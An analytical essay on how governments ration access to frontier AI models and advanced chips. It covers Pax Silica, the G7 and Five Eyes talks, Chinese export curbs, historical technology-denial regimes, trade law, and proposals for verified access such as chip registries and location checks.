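The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to help allies build AI supply chains that depend less on China. It covers everything from minerals and energy to chips and software. The founders included Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

Signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. They list frontier models among the areas for cooperation and support cooperating to enforce one another's policies on sensitive technology. A new member therefore offers help with export controls and receives a promise that the others will try to share their technology.

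France was one of the strongest critics when the EU debated joining Pax Silica, a US-led chip alliance. Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026) reports that Paris called it an attempt to colonise Europe. France and several other governments asked whether it might limit the EU's freedom to set its own export controls and screen foreign investment. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted to join so that Europe could present a united front to Washington. Greece, Finland and Sweden had already joined individually, which weakened the case for staying out.

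The European Commission confirmed with the State Department that the declaration was not legally binding, and signed it on 25 June. In the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), it presented this as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty. That is less strange than it sounds. Washington needs the Dutch company ASML's machines, so Europe has something to bargain with, and the signature itself cost little. (The EU had made a more expensive commitment in its trade agreement with the United States, to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips.)

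But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still offline on the day the Commission signed. The next day Lutnick restored Mythos 5, but only for selected US organisations. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian developer Cohere, told Axios that governments were concluding they should join Pax Silica, work with American suppliers where possible and "build around what we can't".

The initiative has grown quickly. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries as well as the EU and Taiwan, and notes criticism that it is unfocused and leaves out Canada and Mexico. In June, 35 governments also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which supports wider access to compute alongside "pro-growth" regulation. On 15 November, ten members proposed five working groups on subjects including technology security and the adoption of advanced AI. The State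 Department announced a $250 million fund in March, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

Singapore offers the clearest evidence of what membership in Pax Silica is worth. It was a founding member and signed the November declaration, but four days later BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going there. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026) had noted that Pax Silica came with no licensing requirements "yet". BIS may have good reason to check sales to Singapore, given the suspected diversion through companies there. Even so, it gave Singapore no exemption for being a partner, though it did exempt American companies operating there.

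### What allies asked for at Evian

The leaders of the G7 group of wealthy democracies met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, three days after the directive to Anthropic. President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier AI but criticised their reaction as "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reported. He urged the United States not to keep the best models to itself, and warned that American AI companies could lose value if their products could be switched off suddenly. As a first step, he wanted the allies' security agencies to cooperate. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

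It is reasonable for France to seek access to American models while also paying to develop its own. A French bank needs to find its software flaws this year, while a French competitor to Anthropic might take many years to build, if one ever succeeds. Even a second-best domestic supplier would make an American cutoff less damaging and so strengthen France's position in negotiations. But France couldn't spend the same money on using American models more widely, and the supplier would still need Nvidia's chips.

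Macron also looked to Beijing for leverage. *Making China the elephant in the room* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Macron had considered inviting Xi Jinping to the summit. Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw this as an attempt to play China off against the United States. This leverage is limited because Europe also depends on China for the minerals its clean energy industry needs.

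The other allies asked for similar things in ways that suited their strengths:

- **Britain** relied on its skill in testing models. In April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work with other "middle powers" on AI security, but that this would not weaken its relationship with the United States, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*.
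- **Japan** negotiated for Mythos through the US Treasury and avoided a public quarrel. It had been in Pax Silica from the start, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit* (2026) explained by the importance of economic security. Japanese companies make many of the materials and machines that chip factories use.
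- **The EU** sought a regular technology dialogue with Washington that would cover frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told Axios that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".
- **Canada** has a developer of its own in Cohere. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told the summit that the G7 should produce the world's second most capable AI as well as the most capable, so that China would no longer hold second place.

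*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that the leaders agreed to share data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. They also asked their cyber experts to exchange more information. These measures could help a government judge how dangerous a model is, but they don't give it the right to use one. Macron expected wider access within weeks.

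### What "timely access" meant

Ministers from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, came closer to an explicit commitment when they met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. Their statement, the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), commits them to work more closely with industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models". They also discussed which model characteristics might call for extra government scrutiny, and compared the results of exercises in which officials rehearsed an AI emergency.

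Within a month, the public learned that the White House had asked Britain's AI Security Institute to wait for American testing. An American official could argue that this kept the Sydney promise, since the ministers had not defined "timely" and Britain would still get the models eventually. The ministers in Sydney were responsible for home affairs and security, while the Commerce Department runs export controls and the White House made the request. If the United States' closest intelligence partners could not get a firm date, Poland and Brazil are unlikely to get one.

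### China's openness and its limits

China's government presents itself as the defender of countries that American controls exclude. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 states that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. China's developers made this message somewhat more credible by publishing models that start-ups in countries such as Kenya could download.

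A year later, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had spent the past month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's best models. The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* reports that the proposals covered both open-weight and closed models, including some not yet released. Officials also considered treating the theft or leaking of closed models as a national security crime and restricting who could invest in Chinese AI companies.

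The three levels of control often described in accounts of the plan came from a panel of Chinese legal scholars. Under their scheme, developers of basic tools would only have to file some information with the government, stronger models would need a security review, and the most sensitive ones would stay inside China. Reuters could not find out how the ministry's own limits would work.

Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing wanted influence over releases similar to Washington's, but Chinese regulators had no standard procedure for exercising it. If a Chinese company published a model as good at hacking as Mythos, American attackers without access to Mythos could use the Chinese model against China, or against a third country that might blame Beijing. But cutting off every new release could ruin China's position in foreign markets.

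In July, officials were considering limits that might apply only to future models, but they had made no decisions and had no timetable. Chinese models were still widely available abroad in November, so Beijing had not cut off foreign users altogether, though a developer could have kept a stronger model within China without outsiders knowing.

The discussions suggest that China's willingness to publish its AI models depends partly on those models trailing American ones. Publishing a model carries little security risk when a better American one is already on sale. The risk grows as Chinese models approach the frontier, and Beijing then faces much the same choice as Washington.

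### Which countries have moved up?

Qatar, a country of around three million people, has made the most obvious gain. On 23 November 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for the country through 2028, according to its announcement, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar's national AI company, QAI, can have 100,000 of them, about twice the number of H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have let a capped country import by the end of 2027.

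In return, Qatar accepted security requirements, checks on customers and continuous monitoring by BIS. The department also linked the agreement to a May 2025 economic partnership that it valued at $1.2 trillion or more, including investment in the United States. That is over five times Qatar's annual economic output, so the figure is better read as an aspiration than as what Qatar is giving in exchange for the chips. The other 200,000 chips will go to data centres that American companies run. Qatar will have much more compute on its territory, but it will control only a third of the new chips and will need US approval for more.

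India has gained better access to chips without giving up nearly as much. The Diffusion Rule would have capped its imports, but most Indian buyers now need no licence, mainly because Washington withdrew the rule in May 2025, nine months before India joined Pax Silica. India's size still helps it. The Carnegie Endowment notes American concern about India's growing dependence on Chinese technology, which gives Washington a reason to offer attractive terms. At the signing in February, Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, said "we say no to weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). Four months later, India lost access to Fable 5, along with everyone else.

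Brazil has moved down the hierarchy, and since November buyers there have needed licences for advanced chips, even though the country has a large economy, plentiful hydroelectric power and some of the world's biggest reserves of rare earths. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and Panama were due to join Pax Silica in June, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). BIS says it is worried about diversion, so a better record of tracking chips might help Brazil more than an offer of minerals.

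Other countries have used minerals or geography to gain a place in the supply chain. Helberg announced a joint economic zone in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies, and up to $50 million for a system to check and speed up cargo passing through Panama. These projects may bring investment, but neither is an agreement to supply chips for training AI.

African governments have gained less. None of the nine new members announced in June was African. Kenya joined some discussions at Evian as a guest, but Agathe Demarais of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Osmonbekov that pledges to include developing economies would probably attract little or no American interest. Washington had signed more than 28 critical minerals agreements by July, compared with a few large chip deals with Gulf states. One of its mineral partners is the Democratic Republic of Congo, where Anthropic did not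 officially allow people to use Claude until September, nine months after the two governments signed a partnership.

Countries seem to get more access to AI by offering capital and energy than by offering minerals. A Gulf state can pay for a data centre, supply it with electricity and invest in the American companies that will use it. A country can export cobalt without anyone building a data centre there, so it has to ask for one separately. African governments might get better terms if several negotiated together, because they could then offer American companies a larger market as well as ore.

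### Has any government counted the ranking as a cost?

American officials mostly treat the hierarchy as a benefit. The Commerce Department said its agreement with Qatar "secures America's status as the world's leading SI power". Trump told Axios, "The problem we have is that we are leading everybody by a lot", but then blamed Europe for losing its entrepreneurial spirit. Countries lower in the hierarchy usually describe it as a grievance, as Macron did at Evian and Li did in Shanghai. Both leaders want a higher place for their own countries, and Beijing has considered withholding its best models from the countries it claims to speak for.

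The US government has occasionally come close to considering how far its export controls might leave other countries behind. The Trump administration objected to the "second-tier status" that the Diffusion Rule gave many countries, but it was concerned about the damage to American diplomacy. Under Biden, the Bureau of Industry and Security had gone a little further, because the rule's licence-free allowance protected universities' access to AI, though it did nothing to limit how far their countries might fall behind.

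No government appears to have published an estimate of how much its restrictions harm the people they exclude, such as how many months they delay a better diagnostic tool for a Brazilian hospital. Brazil could produce such an estimate itself. BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until mid-January 2027, although the rule is already in force.

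## Is it fair or lawful for a few states to ration a technology?

Governments rationed technology long before AI. Since 1949, groups of states have restricted nuclear equipment, machine tools, computers and encryption software, usually for security reasons and often over the objections of the countries they excluded. Enough time has passed to see how well those restrictions worked and what the excluded countries got in return.

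### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, as the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done. Under the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, every other member promises never to acquire such weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that it isn't diverting nuclear material to make them.

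In return, Article IV recognises members' "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and entitles them to the "fullest possible exchange" of related equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In public it called the treaty discriminatory, because the nuclear powers could keep building weapons, had no firm duty to disarm and escaped inspection. It also said the treaty would hamper peaceful research. In private the government was less sure of some of this. In a top-secret 1968 paper, *Note from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'NPT and Security Assurances'*, Husain called the complaint about the nuclear powers' continued production "purely tactical", though he thought it fair to press them on disarmament. *NPT@50*, published by the Indian defence think tank IDSA,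 concludes that India apparently acted in its national interest, partly to keep open the option of building a bomb.

A self-interested complaint can still be right. The disarmament promise in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no deadline, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, giving up their best chance to make renewal depend on progress towards disarmament. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, defended the country's nuclear tests of that year partly by arguing that the extension had legitimised five countries' arsenals for ever.

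### The suppliers' club

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with the help of a Canadian reactor and American heavy water. According to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*, the explosion broke India's promises to both suppliers that it would use their exports only for peaceful purposes. India called the explosion peaceful and denied breaking any agreement.

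US secretary of state Henry Kissinger responded by secretly organising the main nuclear exporters. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) shows that he chose a small, discreet meeting over a large public conference. Seven governments, including the Soviet Union, founded what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France, which had not signed the NPT, feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves.

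France had good reason to worry about that. The group's early guidelines applied only to exports to countries without nuclear weapons, according to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025). They called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce fuel for reactors or material for bombs. Suppliers could therefore refuse this technology to a country that had signed the NPT and passed every inspection, even though Article IV of the treaty seemed to promise it. In November 1975 the group discussed admitting customer countries but made no decision.

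The controls worked poorly at first. The group stopped meeting in 1978, largely because France would not make buyers open all their nuclear sites to inspection. It resumed only in 1991, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme. By 1976 Britain knew that Pakistan was buying equipment for its own programme that the controls did not cover, but Stewart found that suppliers took several years to coordinate a response. India and Pakistan both tested weapons in 1998. Even so, only four countries besides the original five have nuclear weapons today. President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s.

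India eventually got unusually good terms. In 2008, under heavy American pressure, the group exempted it from the rule that buyers must accept inspection of all their nuclear sites. India repeated its pledge not to test and agreed to inspections at civilian sites of its choosing, but it kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT. The group has still not let India join, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

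India thus gained much of the civilian nuclear trade that NPT members had given up nuclear weapons to get. A government applying this to AI might conclude that it is better off building the restricted technology first and negotiating later.

### CoCom and its successor

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, offered the countries it targeted nothing in return. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Members could ask for exceptions, and in the 1970s they asked for thousands a year.

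The Soviet Union stole much of the technology it couldn't buy. Lind and Mastanduno, in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), report that about 1,000 KGB agents were working on these thefts by the early 1980s. Companies in member countries also broke the rules. Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviets machine tools that helped them make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba agreed to the sale after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment.

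The Soviet Union never caught up in computing, but it is unclear how much of this was due to CoCom. The US Defense Department calculated that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years a decade later. However, Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* reports that in 1986 the CIA put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind. The agency judged that controls were only "possibly" a cause and put more blame on Soviet management. Merton also cites a 1975 survey which found that 85 per cent of Soviet design offices were still copying drawings by hand, years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers.

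ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* is more favourable and says that CoCom worked for practical purposes. That is plausible if the aim was to help preserve a Western lead. But CoCom's record is a poor guide to how similar controls would affect China, whose companies are far better at using foreign technology than Soviet enterprises were.

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, included countries that CoCom had targeted. It began in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia and Poland, according to its own history. It now has 42, including India but not China. Members agree on a list of sensitive goods and exchange information, but each decides for itself what to export.

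The rules became weaker after their former targets gained a say in them. Members must agree unanimously to change the list, so Russia has been able to obstruct controls on new technology, including advanced chips. This is one reason Washington now acts alone or with a few allies.

### A supercomputer for the monsoon

In October 1987 the United States agreed to sell India a Cray XMP-14 supercomputer but not the more powerful XMP-24 that India had requested, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The refusal was therefore only partial, although people often say that the United States refused to sell India a supercomputer, so India built a better one. Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987) records an Indian minister telling parliament that the two models used identical processors and that the smaller one met India's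 needs.

India put the computer in a weather forecasting centre in Delhi, where it remained under direct US security until 1994. Indian scientists who wanted to use it for work on a combat aircraft and missiles were turned away.

Stuart Auerbach's Washington Post report of March 1993, reproduced in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021), describes a second Cray, a $10 million machine built for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore but never delivered there. American officials argued for two years about how to stop India from using it for nuclear weapons. They proposed stationing Cray's staff at the institute, but India objected, according to *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers* (Halan, 1993). India gave up on the purchase in December 1992.

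By then India had been selling its own supercomputer, the PARAM, for more than a year, so losing the second Cray cannot have prompted it. The government had paid for the project after tiring of earlier licensing disputes. The PARAM linked up to 256 small processors of a widely available British design. Auerbach reported that the latest model cost $350,000 and was 28 times as powerful as the undelivered Cray, whose technology was 11 years old. Its 14 buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany.

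The PARAM was still far less powerful than Cray's best machines, and it was harder to use because buyers had to adapt their own programs. An engineer who had left the PARAM project to work for Cray's new owner said weather software did not give exact results on it, but the project's director disputed this. By 1996 Washington had relaxed its controls, and even India's main atomic research centre, which had built its own supercomputers, was planning to buy a Cray, according to Martin and Raghuram in *Fray over Cray*.

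India had therefore matched the computer it was denied, but not the most advanced ones. Gary Milhollin, an American opponent of the sale, thought this vindicated the policy, because being able to make a pistol doesn't entitle anyone to buy an assault rifle. India still tested nuclear weapons in 1998 despite the delay. Cray lost a customer because of the delay, which also encouraged a competitor.

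### Encryption that anyone could write

In the early 1990s, US law treated strong encryption as a munition. Michael Aaron Cody (2026) recounts in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that federal officials investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann over the spread of his email encryption software. Software companies began making weaker versions for foreigners. Netscape's web browser, for example, used 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys in most other countries. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the American version was 2^88 times harder to break by guessing.

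These controls on encryption exports failed within a few years because programmers abroad could write strong encryption from published mathematics. In 1996 the Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's lighter controls. Foreigners soon had the technology without having promised anything in return.

In 2013, Wassenaar's members tried to control software for breaking into computers, but their definitions also covered tools that security testers use legitimately. After protests, the US Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule for implementing the controls. AI models that find software flaws present the same difficulty, because security testers can use them too.

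Cody argues that controls on AI models will fail as the encryption controls did, because a trained model is only a file. The argument is convincing for open-weight models, but nobody can rebuild a closed frontier model from a mathematics paper on an ordinary computer.

Goswami (2026), in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, concludes that denial works only if several countries control the supply together, the target can't easily develop its own version, and the target has no other partners. Encryption met none of these conditions. For advanced chips, the conditions fit Kenya much better than China, so a control can be most effective against countries it was never meant to weaken.

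### What the law allows

International law generally lets a state decide what leaves its territory. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), the law student Shivam Kumar calls the limits on this right modest.

The main legal limits on export controls are in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers. It generally prohibits quotas and restrictive licences on exports, and requires members to treat one another equally. But Article XXI lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in circumstances that include war, other emergencies in international relations, and the supply of armed forces.

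The United States holds that each country judges for itself whether the security exception applies. A WTO panel disagreed in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods on their way to Central Asia. The panel held that it had the power to decide whether an emergency existed. It also held that a state may largely define its own security interests, but must do so in good faith, and that its measures must be plausibly connected to those interests. Russia won because the panel found that its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency.

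Two broader principles offer excluded states more rhetorical than legal help. One is the sovereign equality of states, recognised in Article 2(1) of the UN Charter, which Kumar argues is undermined by a hierarchy of access to computing power. But sovereign equality concerns legal status, and it protects the United States' right to control its own exports. The principle is more useful against the foreign direct product rule, because that rule restricts sales between other countries.

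Kumar also relies on the UN's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development. Many developing countries regard development as a human right that obliges rich states to cooperate. The declaration is not a treaty, however, and the United States cast the only vote against it.

### What could Brazil take to a tribunal?

Brazil would have one of the better cases, because the November 2026 rule treats Brazilian companies worse than Mexican ones and worse than American companies building in Brazil. Brazil could ask the WTO for a panel and argue that the rule restricts exports and discriminates. It could add that chips are as easy to steal from an American company's data centre in São Paulo as from a Brazilian one. Washington would probably reply that it can supervise and punish American companies more easily.

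The panel would then have to decide whether tension between the United States and China is an emergency that justifies restricting exports to Brazil. No panel has yet ruled on AI chip controls, although China filed a complaint about them in December 2022.

Winning a WTO case might not help much, because the losing government can stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing it. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because Washington has blocked the appointment of judges. When a panel rejected the United States' security defence and ruled against its steel tariffs in 2022, the United States appealed.

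Other routes look worse:

- **Hosted models:** A complaint about losing access to a model would probably fall outside GATT, which covers goods. The WTO's agreement on services mainly protects foreign sellers rather than foreign customers.
- **The International Court of Justice:** The United States ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s. The UN General Assembly could request an advisory opinion, but this would not be binding. In 1996 the judges unanimously advised that states must pursue nuclear disarmament talks to a conclusion, and the nuclear powers still have their weapons.
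- **American courts:** Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies. A constitutional claim might still be possible, but a foreign government would struggle to bring one.

Kumar says that a country in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier had no legal forum in which to contest its place. This slightly understates what the WTO formally offers, but Kumar is right about the likely result.

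### Does a ranking need consent?

Kumar accepts that controls may serve legitimate security interests, but objects that one state sorted all the others without their agreement, did not have to justify the distinctions, and gave them no way to appeal. These are strong objections to the Diffusion Rule, which gave Poland no criteria for joining the top tier, but none of them holds in every case.

A seller does not ordinarily need a buyer's consent to refuse a sale. No supplier should have needed Iraq's permission to withhold parts for a bomb. Iraq had consented to the NPT and still pursued a weapon in secret. Consent matters more when the United States restricts goods that belong to someone else, such as a Dutch machine or a Taiwanese chip.

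Publishing the criteria doesn't guarantee fairness either. The NPT's cut-off date is public and clear, but no country that missed it can ever qualify as a nuclear-weapon state, however responsibly it behaves. Clear technical limits also help companies design products that fall just below them, as Nvidia did with the A800.

Requiring an appeal hearing before every restriction would take too long if attackers were already using a model to shut down power stations. That is a reason to hold the hearing soon after the restriction begins, with a deadline for lifting the restriction if the evidence is weak.

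### Three replies, and where they fail

Defenders of rationing can reply that security benefits everyone. Kenya benefits from there being few nuclear powers, although it isn't one of them. India, however, had lost a war to China in 1962, China had since tested a bomb, and in 1968 the nuclear powers offered India no binding promise of protection. The NPT may have made most countries safer while leaving India more exposed.

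American motives were also mixed. A secret 1974 State Department paper cited the danger of nuclear war as the reason to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. It also warned that nuclear capabilities would make countries feel more independent, "diminishing American influence".

Another reply is that inventors owe no one their newest product. This is reasonable when a company chooses not to sell. It doesn't apply when a government overrules the company, as happened with the second Cray, which its maker wanted to deliver, and Fable 5, which Anthropic wanted to keep online. The argument also doesn't justify a sudden withdrawal, because a hospital that relies on a model has more to lose than one that never had it.

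The most serious argument against equal access is that it could put every country in equal danger. Jaswant Singh asked why nuclear deterrence should not work for India if it worked for the West. Pakistan tested its own weapons about two weeks after India's tests, and each country then had to live with an openly nuclear-armed rival. Wider access to encryption, by contrast, mostly made shops, banks and their customers safer, because people everywhere could protect their messages. AI that finds software flaws is somewhere in between, because it helps whoever uses it first, whether attacker or defender.

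### Fairer criteria would still sort countries

Kumar wants public, principled criteria, a voice for the affected states and some form of review. He acknowledges that such a system would still sort countries, and that those with the most advanced technology would have the most influence over what counted as principled.

According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, membership is open without discrimination to any country that meets the published criteria. One of these is that the country produces or exports arms or related dual-use goods. This excludes many of the states that can only buy such goods, even if their records are spotless.

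Kumar argues that shared governance need not be perfectly just to be better than none, and he considers Wassenaar an improvement on CoCom because more countries take part and can see the rules. That seems right, although Russia's obstruction shows that participation can make controls less effective.

Criteria based on conduct are fairer because a country can act to meet them. Brazil could prove where its chips are and prosecute smugglers, whereas India could never have met the NPT's 1967 deadline for testing a nuclear weapon. But these criteria still favour rich countries. Kenya would find it much harder than Norway to pay for guards, cameras and trained inspectors, and might fail a security test for that reason alone.

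## Could access be widened under agreed security conditions?

Several proposals would keep restrictions on AI but let countries earn exemptions. A country would accept security rules and inspections, and in return its companies could buy advanced chips or use the most capable models. How much this would help an excluded country depends on whether it can afford to meet the conditions and can rely on getting access once it does.

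### The "trusted partners" plan

The least formal proposal came out of the G7 summit in Evian. Leaders discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use American frontier models despite the June ban on foreign users, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Delegates raised the idea mainly with Howard Lutnick, who had imposed the ban, around the summit's opening dinner. Stargardter, in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, reported that partners would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China.

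Few other terms became public. The diplomats did not say what a partner would have to promise, how its compliance would be checked, or how it could lose its status. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* assumes that partners would accept American conditions on use and oversight, which is likely, since only Washington could grant the exemption. Access would also have depended heavily on whether Washington approved countries or individual companies. A French hospital might have qualified automatically if Washington had trusted France, but would have got nothing if it had trusted only one French bank.

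The plan lost its immediate purpose two weeks later, when the Commerce Department lifted the ban. As of December 2026, no government appears to have announced a version for countries. The term is still used for the US government's own programme for early access to new models. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* says this programme may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

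Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, noted in October that the framework behind the programme was still unpublished. It was therefore unclear whether developers could share models with foreign governments. That same week, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that developers could again give Britain early access for safety testing without upsetting the administration. Britain seems to have permission, but the public can't see the rule that allows it or the conditions that might end it.

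### An inspection agency and a chip treaty

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a much more formal bargain, modelled on the nuclear treaties. For Brazil, it would work roughly like this:

1. Brazil passes a law on frontier AI. Developers have to notify the government before training a model above a set amount of computation, assess the risks, protect the weights and let outsiders test the model before its release.
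2. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, checks whether Brazil meets common standards.
3. If Brazil does, the members of a Secure Chips Agreement may sell it the most advanced chips in large quantities.
4. If Brazil later breaks the rules, they stop selling. Brazil keeps the chips it has, but it soon falls behind countries that can buy newer ones.

The agency would develop the standards and check compliance, but the chip-producing countries would control the supply. Belfield thinks the agreement would need only a few active members, because companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply chain. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have three or fewer.

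To catch smugglers, companies would record every transfer of an advanced chip in a registry, and the last recorded holder of a missing chip would be responsible for it. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start. Inspectors would then make random checks. They wouldn't need to check every chip, because training a frontier model takes a great many of them.

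Secret training on legally purchased chips would be harder to detect. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects trade secrets but also means the auditor can't tell a secret training run from a busy day at a cloud company without further evidence.

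All this could take a long time to negotiate. The IAEA's model agreement on inspections came 13 years after the agency's founding. In the 1990s, the American drug industry lobbied against a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons because companies feared losing trade secrets. AI developers would have similar fears. Belfield hoped the new agency would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, but such cooperation is unreliable even between close allies. In September 2026, the White House briefly tried to make Britain's institute wait for American testing.

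A bigger obstacle is that the United States would have to give up discretion it finds useful. If an independent agency certified buyers, Washington would have less to bargain with in deals like those it made with the Gulf states. Countries with little to offer, such as Kenya, would gain more from fixed rules but have little power to bring them about.

### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024), who previously worked at OpenAI, proposes an agreement whose members would have to regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep non-members from undercutting either effort, partly through export controls. Most states willing to accept these terms could join, although O'Keefe leaves open whether members would have to be democracies.

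Recipients could choose among several benefits:

- cheaper access to frontier models
- help in adapting models to local needs
- computing capacity reserved for running models
- help in building up their own skills and infrastructure
- cash

O'Keefe wants recipients to take the lead in defining these benefits, because many people in poorer countries feel that the IAEA's programmes fell short of its promises. The benefits also have to be generous enough to compete with Chinese offers that come with fewer conditions.

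In principle, this is a good bargain for Kenya. It has no frontier developers to regulate, so joining would require little of it, and it would get AI services it can't afford now. But the essay doesn't specify amounts, and O'Keefe warns that arms control bodies have persistently struggled to get enough money.

An international body would issue the standards, and each government would enforce them at home. The body's experts would inspect members, and members would review one another, as countries do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The most powerful members would also use their intelligence services to check compliance. A country that cheated would risk expulsion and the loss of access to advanced chips and models.

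That penalty would deter Kenya much more than the United States. If Washington cut off every foreign user overnight, as it did in June, the other members couldn't punish it by withholding American models. The Netherlands and Taiwan could threaten to withhold machines or chips, but doing so would hurt their own companies. O'Keefe suggests procedures to restrain powerful members from acting alone, but Washington would have to accept them in advance and then follow them.

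Making benefits safe for the supplier also conflicts with making them useful to the recipient. O'Keefe worries that a country could collect chips and model weights, leave the agreement and keep them. Hosted access avoids this because the supplier can end it, but it leaves the recipient as dependent as before. Training engineers partly resolves the conflict. Kenya would keep the engineers if it left the agreement, provided they didn't emigrate, and they couldn't build a frontier model without a large supply of chips.

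### Which technical tools already exist?

Some restrictions are broad because officials can't tell who has a chip or who is using a model. Better tools for checking this could let them restrict fewer people.

| Tool | Status in December 2026 | Restriction it could replace | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure data centres abroad | Part of existing chip deals, such as Qatar's | Refusing large chip orders | The host government could seize the building |
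| Chips that report their location | Optional software exists; Congress is considering a requirement | Judging buyers by their country | Location doesn't show who is renting the chip |
| Chips that can't join large clusters or need regular approval to run | Designs | Banning sales of advanced chips | Whoever controls the approvals can switch off the chips |
| Hosted access with identity checks | In use | Bans by nationality | Users can share accounts or use false documents |
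| Access to cyber abilities for defence only | In use | Withholding a model from everyone | A list of flaws can also help an attacker |

A chip can prove roughly where it is because signals take time to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than:

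200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

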